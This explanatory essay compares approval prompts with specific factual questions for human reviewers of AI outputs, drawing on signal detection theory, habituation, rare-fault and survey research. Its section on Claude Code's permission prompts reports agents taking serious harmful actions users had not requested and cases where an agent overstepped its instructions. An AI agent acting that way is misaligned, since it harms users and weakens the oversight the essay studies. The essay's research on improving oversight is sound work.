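# Asking reviewers of AI outputs specific factual questions or asking for their approval

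## What is the difference between endorsing an output and answering a question about it?

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has written or proposes to do before anyone acts on it. Reviewers most often get an endorsement prompt, a request to approve or reject the whole output. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of approval the most common safeguard for AI agents, which are systems that search inboxes, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf.

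A reviewer can also be asked a specific question about one checkable fact that the output contains or relies on. Commercial software already supports this. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* describes a step in an automated workflow that sends a person a form with fields they must fill in before the workflow continues.

Suppose clause 9 of a supply contract lets either party end the agreement on 60 days' written notice. An AI system's summary of the contract gives the notice period as 30 days but is otherwise correct. A manager who trusts the summary and wants to leave the contract by the end of December will send notice on 1 December and stay bound until the end of January.

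### Five ways to ask about one notice period

The reviewer of that summary has the contract to hand. The review screen could carry any of these requests.

| Form of request | Wording | What a reviewer can enter without opening the contract | What to score the answer against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement prompt | "Approve or reject this summary." | "Approve" | A verdict on the whole summary, if someone has one |
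| Attestation item | "I have checked the dates." | A tick | Nothing in the contract |
| Yes/no question | "Is the notice period 30 days?" | "Yes" | Clause 9 |
| Open-answer question | "What notice period does clause 9 give?" | "30 days", copied from the summary | Clause 9 |
| Open-answer question before the summary appears | "What notice period does clause 9 give?" | A guess | Clause 9 |

An "approve" is very weak evidence about what the reviewer did. Someone who compared the two documents and missed the discrepancy leaves the same record as someone who never opened the contract. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly observes that in code review, a change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified. A "reject" is stronger evidence, though weaker than it seems. The reviewer may have disliked the summary's tone and never thought about clause 9,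 but the rejection will still count as a caught error unless the reviewer also has to name the fault.

The attestation item is about the reviewer's conduct rather than the contract. A reviewer can honestly tick "I have checked the dates" and still miss the error, for instance by checking only that the dates in the summary are consistent with one another. A literal-minded reviewer might also not count a notice period as a date, because it is a length of time. The tick does record who vouched for the check, which matters to an organisation that wants to hold someone accountable for mistakes. But because the expected response is always a tick, an answer key can't show who checked properly. That would take another record, such as a log of whether the reviewer opened clause 9.

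The question "Is the notice period 30 days?" is again about the contract, so anyone who has the contract can mark the answer. But a reviewer who guesses will be right half the time. A subtler problem arises when the screen takes the figure in each question from the summary under review. "Yes" is then the right answer whenever the summary is accurate, so a reviewer who always answers "yes" is wrong only on the faulty summaries, where it matters. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, also makes reviewers more likely to answer "yes". A designer can reduce this problem by sometimes asking about a figure that appears in neither document, so that "no" is often the right answer for accurate summaries too.

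A reviewer who answers the open question with "60 days" has almost certainly read clause 9, because the summary says "30 days". If the summary had been right, the correct answer, "30 days", could have come from either document. So a correct open answer is good evidence of reading only when the AI is wrong. Pre-filling the answer removes even that evidence, because leaving "30 days" in the box takes no more work than clicking "approve".

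The open question also lets software catch an error the reviewer hasn't noticed. Once the reviewer enters "60 days", software can compare it with the summary's "30 days" and flag the mismatch, without the reviewer having to decide to object. But this creates a new source of false alarms. A reviewer who misreads clause 9 will trigger a mismatch against a correct summary, and the software needs a rule for whether "two months" matches "60 days".

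A reviewer who answers before seeing the summary cannot copy from it. A right answer then means that the reviewer found the figure in the contract, already knew it, or guessed it, and any agreement with the AI comes from two separate readings. The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save. An organisation that asked for every fact this way would have no use for the summary.

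*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two judgments that a forensic analyst faces when software suggests a suspect, "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?" Once the software has given a recommendation, the analyst tends to merge the two. Similarly, "What notice period does clause 9 give?" is a question about the world, and "Approve?" is a question about trust. "Is the notice period 30 days?" is worded as a question about the contract, but a reviewer with the summary on the screen can easily treat it as a question about whether to believe the summary.

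Contract lawyers were working from lists of specific questions before anyone proposed such lists for AI review. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 510 commercial contracts that law students and lawyers labelled by hand, lists 41 kinds of clause to look for, most of them phrased as questions. Some are open ("What is the notice period required to terminate renewal?"), and many are yes/no, such as whether a party can end the contract without cause. The paper separates finding what a contract provides from advising a client on what it means for the business, and only the finding lends itself to questions with one right answer.

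Some contract clauses are hard to check with a single question. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) points out that a reader can verify a claim about a $5,000,000 liability cap or a termination date by comparing it directly with the source. It contrasts these with a supplier's duty to indemnify the buyer, which is subject to an exception in another section and limited to products made before a certain date. A reviewer would need several questions to check that a summary preserves the duty, the exception, the scope and the date. A correct answer about clause 9 also doesn't show whether the summary left out an automatic renewal in clause 10.

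### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

To compare the forms, an organisation needs a set of outputs whose faults it already knows, perhaps because it planted them (seeded errors). It also needs one measure that works for every form, and the obvious choice is whether the reviewer flags the output. Rejecting the output on an approval screen counts as a flag, and so does giving an answer to an open question that differs from the summary's.

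The catch rate, *H*, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false rejection rate, *F*, is the share of sound outputs they flag. Neither rate means much without the other. Hossain and colleagues note that an interface can reduce unsafe approvals by leading reviewers to reject everything, so they also measure approval of legitimate requests.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, gives a way to read the two rates together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. In the contract case it goes like this. Every summary arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty summaries arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound summaries look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer objects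 when suspicion passes a certain level, the response threshold (the theory's own word is "criterion"). Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups, or how well the reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever the reviewer's readiness to object. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

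The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2.05. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the reviewer objects readily.

That reading of c depends on treating a flag as the "yes" response. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is about language models as overseers, also does this, counting the rejection of an error as a hit. For Benk and Miller, a hit is detecting a theme that is present in a word puzzle, so a negative c there indicates a readiness to accept. Anyone comparing values of c across papers first has to check which response each paper treats as "yes".

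Suppose reviewers using an approve-or-reject screen flag 14% of faulty summaries and 2% of sound ones. Since z(14%) is about −1.08 and z(2%) is about −2.05, d′ is about 0.97 and c is about 1.57. These reviewers have some ability to tell faulty summaries from sound ones, but they very rarely object.

Suppose a new screen leaves d′ unchanged and lowers c to 0.5. Solving the formulas for z(H) and z(F) gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, or about −0.01, and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, or about −0.99. The catch rate is now about 49% and the false rejection rate about 16%. For 1,000 summaries, 100 of them faulty, the table compares this screen with one that reaches the same catch rate with no extra false rejections.

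| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c | Faulty summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 14% | 2% | 0.97 | 1.57 | 14 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 89.6% |
| Lower threshold only | 49% | 16% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 49 of 100 | 144 of 900 | 80.5% |
| Higher sensitivity | 49% | 2% | 2.03 | 1.04 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 93.1% |

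On the lower-threshold screen, the catch rate has more than tripled because the reviewers object more often, but they are no better at telling faulty summaries from sound ones. A line in red type reading "many of these summaries contain errors" might have the same effect. Catch rates alone would not distinguish this screen from the one that improved the reviewers' ability to tell them apart. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a reviewer who approved all 1,000 summaries unread would score 90%, slightly better than the reviewers on the original screen.

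A lower threshold can still be useful. In the invented screen, it produces 35 more catches and 126 more false rejections, or between three and four needless rechecks for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if a missed notice period costs a month's fees and a recheck takes five minutes. But reviewers have not become better at distinguishing errors from correct outputs, and if a warning would have moved the threshold just as far, this result gives no reason to write specific questions.

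Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of this tendency. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Automation bias could show up in either of the two measures. A reviewer who trusts the summary and never opens clause 9 has no reason to be suspicious, which lowers sensitivity. A reviewer who sees "60 days" in the contract but still defers to the machine has set a high threshold.

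According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a normal curve for both sound and faulty items, with the same spread in each. Approve-or-reject decisions can't be used to test these assumptions, but graded ratings, such as "certainly faulty" to "certainly sound", can. Equal spread is the more doubtful assumption. Small tests also raise a practical difficulty, because they can produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items before dividing, for both the faulty and the sound items. A reviewer who flagged none of ten faulty summaries would then have a catch rate of 0.5/11, or about 4.5%.

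### Consistent answers and correct answers

People who favour specific questions tend to claim both that the questions yield more consistent data and that they lead reviewers to catch more errors. Data are consistent when different reviewers, or the same reviewer on different days, give the same answer about the same output. They are accurate when the answers match the contract the AI summarised. If five reviewers all copy "30 days" from the summary but the contract gives a different period, their answers are consistent but inaccurate.

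In the invented case, reviewers agree less often when they catch more faults. Two reviewers who work independently at the original screen's rates will give the same verdict on about 94% of the 1,000 summaries, and each will catch 14 faults. With the lower threshold, they agree on only about 71%, but each catches 49 faults. Agreement on the original screen is high almost entirely because both reviewers approve nearly every summary.

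Reviewers who are equally good at spotting errors can also disagree about whether to approve an output. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists once found it disturbing and rather mysterious that different readers classified the same X-ray differently, until they learned that this was partly because the readers used different thresholds. Reviewers of the contract summary could split in the same way, with one rejecting it over a wrong notice period and another approving it but planning to mention the error to a colleague. If asked for the notice period, both would type "60 days" into an open box. Their recorded answers would then agree, even though neither had noticed anything new.

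The one firm link between the claims is that inconsistency limits accuracy. If two reviewers give conflicting answers to a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. But reviewers who agree can both be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues had three further annotators verify each label in their contracts so that the labels would be "consistent and correct", which are separate aims. An organisation can test the consistency claim without an answer key by giving the same outputs to several reviewers. To test the claim about errors, it has to know where the faults are and also count the flags on sound outputs.

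## What happens when people are asked only to approve or confirm?

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the developer for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test of how well people use these approval requests to stop dangerous actions.

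Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation focused on the permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the ordinary one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

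Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, a model that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. These included 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers rejected only 6 commands that the check had allowed, so adding their rejections to the check's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

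Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether testers were randomly assigned to see it early or late. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the start.

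In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more revealing. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without asking, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

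Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans also come with an approve-or-reject choice, so that format alone does not keep people from objecting. But developers have many reasons other than errors to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach, and Anthropic did not check the rejected plans against known faults. The timing also differs, since developers use a plan to decide what happens next, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts work already under way.

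Every tester in the experiment got the approval prompt, and none had to answer a specific question such as "Which folder will this command delete?" The result therefore shows a great deal of room for improvement, but not whether asking specific questions would help.

The article also gives no false rejection rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they rejected 3% of ordinary commands, as real users do, d′ would be about 0.78 and c about 1.49, meaning that they had some ability to spot danger but were very reluctant to reject commands. If they rejected ordinary commands at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, d′ would be zero and their 143 catches would be no better than chance. Anthropic's earlier article gives both error rates for the automated check. The version tested then blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had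 overstepped its instructions.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, though a developer absorbed in a problem might read less. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, since it planned to replace the prompts with the automated check in new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. The gap between 13.6% and 89% also depends heavily on the choice of test commands, and commands that a model recognises easily and a person does not would widen it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

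Its data from real sessions agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the severity, and the comparison was not randomised, so people who choose to approve each step by hand may be doing riskier work.

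### Habituation

The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain habituation in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* as a by-product of learning. The brain builds a model of something when it first encounters it, then automatically compares later encounters with that model. When they look alike, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to what is actually there. A permission prompt is very likely to have this effect, because its layout stays the same while the one line that matters changes.

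Their field experiment, published in 2018, followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday the students had to use their own phones to download and rank three apps from an unfamiliar app store. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students never to accept four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and made them pass a quiz on the list.

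At the start, students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. The students still knew what was risky. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, but they had become less likely to act on that concern when the warning appeared.

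The decline occurred even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Their response partly recovered after a break of a day or more. Boredom with the task may have contributed, since students had to find another app to evaluate each time they refused one. The researchers scored only the responses to risky apps, so it is unclear whether the students also became quicker to accept harmless ones.

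Changing the design of the warning helps because the new screen no longer matches the user's mental model of the old one. But users still don't have to show that they understand the permission, and the students who saw the changed designs were still accepting about a quarter of the forbidden apps at the end.

### Rare faults

More than a third of the warnings in the app-store experiment concerned a forbidden permission. Reviewers of a reasonably good AI system see faults much less often, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Psychologists have found this in visual search, where people look for a target among distracting objects, as an airport screener looks for a knife in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of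 the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It arises at prevalence rates that are normal in some professions. For example, screening mammography in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern of misses as untrained people.

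According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), studies consistently find that the misses come mainly from a shift in the response threshold, with little change in sensitivity. A leading account distinguishes how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target from how long the person will search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. They usually raise fewer false alarms as well, so the change can look like good judgment to anyone who counts only complaints.

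Part of the problem may be physical habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses occur because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. Someone who has clicked "approve" on 80 prompts in a row is in a similar position and might recognise the danger just after clicking.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on accuracy helped people detect more rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

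These results may not carry over directly to AI review, because laboratory studies often tell people after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues cite recent experiments, one on spotting road hazards and another on identifying abnormal blood cells, in which rarity made people reluctant to respond only when they received such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even became more inclined to see the rare category. A contract reviewer may not learn for months, if ever, that a notice period was wrong, so the effect could be weaker in contract review than in the laboratory. A developer who approves commands, however, gets a kind of feedback all day, as one command after another runs without trouble.

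Habituation and rarity call for somewhat different remedies. A habituated reviewer may never take in the line that matters, so anything that makes them read it should help. A reviewer with a high threshold for objecting may read the line, feel a slight doubt and approve anyway. An open-answer question could in principle help that reviewer, because answering it does not require a decision to object, but it would do little for someone who stops looking before finding the line. Anthropic's results do not show which of these was happening to its testers.

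### Making people read the important line

Computer-security researchers have tried to counter inattention by making users do something with the important text before they can proceed. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three online experiments. In the first, people who thought they were evaluating online games came to a website that seemed to need Microsoft software. A dialog that looked like part of Windows asked whether to install it. The publisher was shown as "Microsoft Corporation" for half of the people and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters, for the others. The dialog came in twelve versions, and 2,277 people reached it.

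One version was an ordinary install-or-cancel dialog. Another added a small pop-up that asked the user to look at the publisher's name and closed when the user clicked "OK". A third made the user retype the name, with copy and paste disabled. In the second experiment, the game requested access to the computer. The harmless request was to store a website cookie, and the suspicious one was for access to all files and folders.

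The table gives the share of people who went ahead in several of these versions. The last two columns show the results of applying the signal-detection formulas to the paper's counts, with refusal as the "yes" response. Each person made only one decision, so these values describe groups.

| Version of the dialog | Went ahead, suspicious case | Went ahead, harmless case | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
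| Installation: plain | 61% | 63% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Installation: "look at the publisher", then OK | 55% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Installation: retype the publisher | 32% | 60% | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Permission: plain | 51% | 57% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Permission: highlight and ten-second wait | 19% | 24% | 0.16 | −0.80 |
| Permission: retype the permission | 7% | 23% | 0.74 | −1.10 |

With the plain installation dialog, people were almost as willing to install software from "Miicr0s0ft" as from Microsoft. Retyping the name halved the suspicious installations and barely reduced the genuine ones. The improvement is mainly in sensitivity, so this is much better evidence than a catch rate alone. The pop-up had less effect, and the researchers dropped it from their later experiments. It is close to an attestation item, because the user only acknowledges an instruction to look.

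For permissions, retyping nearly eliminated consent to the dangerous request, but it also cut consent to the harmless one from 57% to 23%, presumably because some people decided the game was not worth the typing. The ten-second wait made people refuse both requests far more often but did not help them tell the two apart, a clear case of a lower threshold for refusing with no gain in sensitivity. Each of these smaller groups had only about 30 to 40 people, so the d′ values are rough. Retyping's advantage over the plain dialog was statistically significant in this experiment only when the researchers excluded people who had knowingly consented to the suspicious request.

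Retyping the publisher's name did make people read it. Of the 53 people who installed the suspicious software from the plain dialog, only 9 could later pick out the publisher's name from a list, compared with 23 of the 31 who installed it after retyping the name. Those 23 had typed "Miicr0s0ft" and remembered it, but still installed the software, so a prompt can make people notice a fact without changing how they interpret it. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often explained that they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

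The third experiment tested the remedy on people who had stopped paying attention. For two and a half minutes, participants clicked "Yes" to dismiss one dialog after another, while a line of text reported how many they had dismissed. Then that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, only 14% of those who saw the plain dialog followed it, compared with 73% of those who had to retype the line each time and 58% of those who had to swipe the mouse across it. Bright yellow-on-black lettering had worked quite well on people seeing it for the first time, but in this experiment 15% of those who saw it followed the instruction.

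Everyone in that experiment had a lot of practice with the dialog, so it could not show how much the practice had reduced their attention. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups with very little practice. With the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition did not seem to reduce the share when people had to retype or swipe.

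A repeat of the experiment only partly reproduced the immunity. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran the plain and swipe versions with the original software. The table shows the share of people who pressed "No" the first time, and the median time people in the repeat spent on the last dialog before the change.

| Dialogs before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 | Time, plain, 2019 | Time, swipe, 2019 |
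|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% | 9.3 s | 32.4 s |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% | 3.0 s | 7.6 s |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% | 2.0 s | 4.7 s |

Swiping was still much better than nothing after 20 dialogs, but in the repeat its advantage shrank with practice. Swiping took half a minute at first but soon took only a few seconds, which suggests that people learned to do it automatically and no longer needed to read the words underneath. Retyping is harder to do automatically when the text varies. It was the slowest method in both of the 2013 security experiments, and Busse and colleagues note that in the 2014 experiment, unlike swiping, it did not get faster with practice.

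Participants in these repetitive tasks lost nothing by clicking through, and the Anthropic experiment has the same weakness. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a larger version, with 1,236 participants, in which some people earned a small bonus for each properly signed message they opened and lost the whole bonus if they opened one signed "Unknown". (The researchers later offered everyone the full bonus.) The bonus reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points compared with no bonus. Among people with the plain dialog, seeing 20 harmless dialogs first increased the share of wrong choices by 16 points. Real stakes would therefore probably have raised the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but a bonus of at most 50 cents did not stop repetition from causing errors in this experiment.

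In all of these experiments, the line that people had to read contained the evidence of danger. Anyone who looks carefully at "Miicr0s0ft" can see that something is wrong, and a developer who knows what commands do can recognize many dangerous ones by reading them. The error in the contract summary can't be found this way. "The notice period is 30 days" looks sensible, and a reviewer could retype it many times without learning that clause 9 gives 60. To catch the error, someone or something has to compare the summary with the contract.

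### Leaving the comparison to software

Connecting two wireless devices, such as a phone and a headset, is a simple case of the same problem. An attacker within range could impersonate each device to the other and read everything that passes between them. To prevent this, each device can compute a short code from the keys it has received. The codes match if the devices are connected directly, and almost certainly differ if an attacker is between them.

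When two devices are being paired, both can display a code and ask the user whether the codes match, or one can display a code for the user to type into the other. *Usability Analysis of Secure Pairing Methods* (Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan, 2007) examined how usable such methods are. Asking for confirmation is less secure when the user isn't paying attention, because a user who confirms a match without looking can let an attacker in. Copying the code inattentively is still safe, because the receiving device compares the typed code with its own and refuses the connection if they differ.

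Copying a code requires some typing, and a mistyped digit causes a false alarm and another attempt. The process can also still end in a yes/no confirmation. If the device that displayed the code has no secure way to receive the result, the user may have to confirm whether the other device accepted the code, and a hurried user can answer wrongly.

Encrypted messaging apps have a longer version of the same check. Signal and WhatsApp derive a 60-digit number from the keys of the two people in a conversation, who can read it to each other to make sure that nobody is intercepting their messages. This again leaves the comparison to people, and it is tedious. Someone who compares only the first and last few digits would accept a number that differs in the middle, and an attacker with enough computing power can search for keys that produce a closely matching number. The apps also let one phone scan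 a code from the other's screen, so software compares all the digits. The users then only have to make sure that they are scanning the right person's phone.

When a user copies a pairing code, the typed answer comes from one source and the device checks it against another, which detects a fault even if the user suspects nothing. Retyping a publisher's name feels much the same to the user, but the installation dialog did not check the typed name against an independent record of who the publisher should be. Retyping could therefore help only by making the user suspicious.

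An open question about the notice period works like the pairing code only if the reviewer takes the answer from clause 9 and not from the summary. The source of the answer matters much more than how much thought or typing it takes. But reading a contract is harder than reading a code off a screen, and a reviewer can copy a figure from the wrong clause.

Many office workers have been asked to approve a login on their phone. After someone enters an employee's password, the company's system may send the employee a notification to approve or deny. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger hundreds of these notifications, until the employee presses "approve" by mistake or to make them stop. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, calls this "MFA fatigue", after multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. CISA's *Implementing Number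 Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) recommends that organisations which rely on such notifications require employees to type a number from the login screen into their phone instead of just pressing "approve".

An employee who is logging in can copy the number from the login screen without thinking about security. If an attacker tries to log in at three in the morning, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the employee cannot approve the request, however tired or annoyed, and sending more notifications does not help the attacker. CISA gives no error rates and does not say how much time the change adds, but its argument that the change stops this attack does not depend on people becoming more careful.

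Number matching doesn't protect an account when the attacker can show the employee the right number. CISA considers it an interim measure, weaker than login methods that resist phishing. In a phishing attack, a convincing fake login page can pass the employee's password to the real site, receive the number and display it for the employee to copy into the phone. A pre-filled answer on a review screen fails in much the same way, because the reviewer no longer has to find the answer.

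## Do specific survey questions measure better than requests to agree?

Survey researchers can ask people whether they agree with a statement, which is like asking a reviewer to approve an output, or ask about the matter directly, which is like asking the reviewer a specific question about the output. They have long compared these two methods. The main worry about asking for agreement is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with almost any assertion. If someone would agree with both "I rarely feel sad" and "I often feel sad", neither answer shows how often they feel sad. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than 100 studies showing that some people have this tendency.

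### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues discuss three explanations for why people tend to agree with statements, and find some evidence for each. Some people are polite by temperament and agree to avoid friction. Others take the statement to be the interviewer's own view and defer because they think the interviewer has higher status or knows more. The third explanation, from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, is that people save effort by settling for a good enough answer, which he calls "satisficing". People tend to test an idea by looking for evidence in its favour, so a respondent who stops thinking early will usually have found a reason to agree but not yet a reason to disagree.

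The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step that requires effort. On his account, anyone who is hurried or distracted before that step is left believing the statement. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, similarly suggest that listeners in conversation may be disposed to agree unless they have a reason not to.

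These explanations have different implications for AI review. If politeness were the main cause, a reviewer working alone at a screen should be largely unaffected. Deference could still affect a reviewer who assumes that the AI system knows more, or that the employer who bought it wants its outputs approved. Effort-saving and Gilbert's account would apply to anyone with a long queue of outputs to review.

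### One question in two forms

Instead of asking people whether they agree with a statement, a researcher can ask an item-specific question, whose answer options name what the researcher wants to measure. Saris and colleagues tested both forms in the European Social Survey, a large interview survey of random samples in many countries. One question was about how doctors treat patients.

| Form | What people were asked | Answer options |
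|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree | "Before doctors decide on a treatment, they usually discuss it with their patient" | Five, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" |
| Item-specific | How often doctors do this | Five, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always" |

Agree/disagree questions take more steps to answer than item-specific ones. Suppose a respondent thinks doctors discuss treatment about two-thirds of the time. On the item-specific form, they only have to find the nearest option. On the agree/disagree form, they must also decide whether two-thirds counts as "usually", and then whether the match is good enough for "agree" or "agree strongly".

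A "disagree" is also ambiguous, because the person might think that doctors rarely discuss treatment or that they always do. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) gives the hypothetical example of a man who disagrees with "I like my wife" because he loves her. Similarly, a reviewer who disagrees that a contract's notice period is 30 days might think that the period is longer or shorter, or that the contract doesn't give one.

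### How Saris and colleagues measured quality

Opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so the researchers judged each form by how the answers correlated with one another. They asked for opinions on whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, treat patients as equals, and discuss treatment with them. All respondents, in 14 countries, first answered the three questions in the item-specific form. About an hour later, after many other questions, a random third of the sample answered them again as agree/disagree statements containing the word "usually". Another random third got the same statements with "rarely" instead.

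The analysis assumes that each recorded answer has three ingredients:

answer = *h* × (systematic part) + random error

systematic part = *v* × (opinion) + *m* × (habit with this form)

Random error makes answers vary for no stable reason, which weakens every correlation. A habit, such as agreeing with everything or never using the word "strongly", instead affects a person's answers to all three statements in the same way. Answers in one form then correlate with one another in a way that people's opinions, as measured in the other form, don't explain. This unexplained correlation let the researchers tell habits from opinions.

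When all variables are on a standard scale, reliability is *h*², the share of the variation in answers that is not random. Validity is *v*², the share of that systematic variation that comes from the opinion rather than the habit. Quality is the product of the two, which is the share of the total variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. The table gives the averages across the 14 countries for two of the three questions.

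| Question and form | Reliability | Validity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss treatment: item-specific | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Discuss treatment: agree/disagree, "usually" | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Discuss treatment: agree/disagree, "rarely" | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Keep the truth from patients: item-specific | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Keep the truth from patients: agree/disagree, "usually" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
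| Keep the truth from patients: agree/disagree, "rarely" | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

The item-specific question about whether doctors discuss treatment had twice the quality of the better agree/disagree form. In the "usually" version, about 37% of the variation in answers came from people's opinions, 22% from how they habitually answer that form of question, and 41% from random error. The question about treating patients as equals gave similar results.

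On the question about doctors keeping the truth from patients, however, the item-specific form did worse than the "usually" statement and no better than the "rarely" one. Saris and colleagues think respondents didn't know what doctors were hiding from them, and a more direct question is little help to people who lack the information to answer it.

In this experiment the item-specific questions always came first, when people were fresher. Other experiments in the series suggest that this is unlikely to fully explain the result. When the researchers reversed the order for questions about people's jobs, the item-specific form still had a quality of about 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for statements that people rated from "not at all true" to "very true". In an experiment on immigration in 23 countries, one group answered the same item-specific questions a second time, when other groups got the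 agree/disagree versions. Quality fell from between 0.85 and 0.89 to about 0.76, but the five-point agree/disagree versions reached only about 0.50. Position therefore explains some of the gap, but less than half.

In these figures, "validity" refers only to how well answers measure respondents' opinions, so a respondent with a firm but mistaken view of how doctors behave could answer with perfect reliability and validity. The experiments are good evidence that item-specific questions record opinions with less noise, but they did not compare answers with what doctors actually do.

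### Experiments that found little difference

Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, compared agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones in the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about whether people feel they can influence politics. The two forms were equally reliable and valid, even among the respondents most likely to agree regardless of content, for whom item-specific questions should have helped most. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree/disagree questions do little harm or item-specific questions do not fix it.

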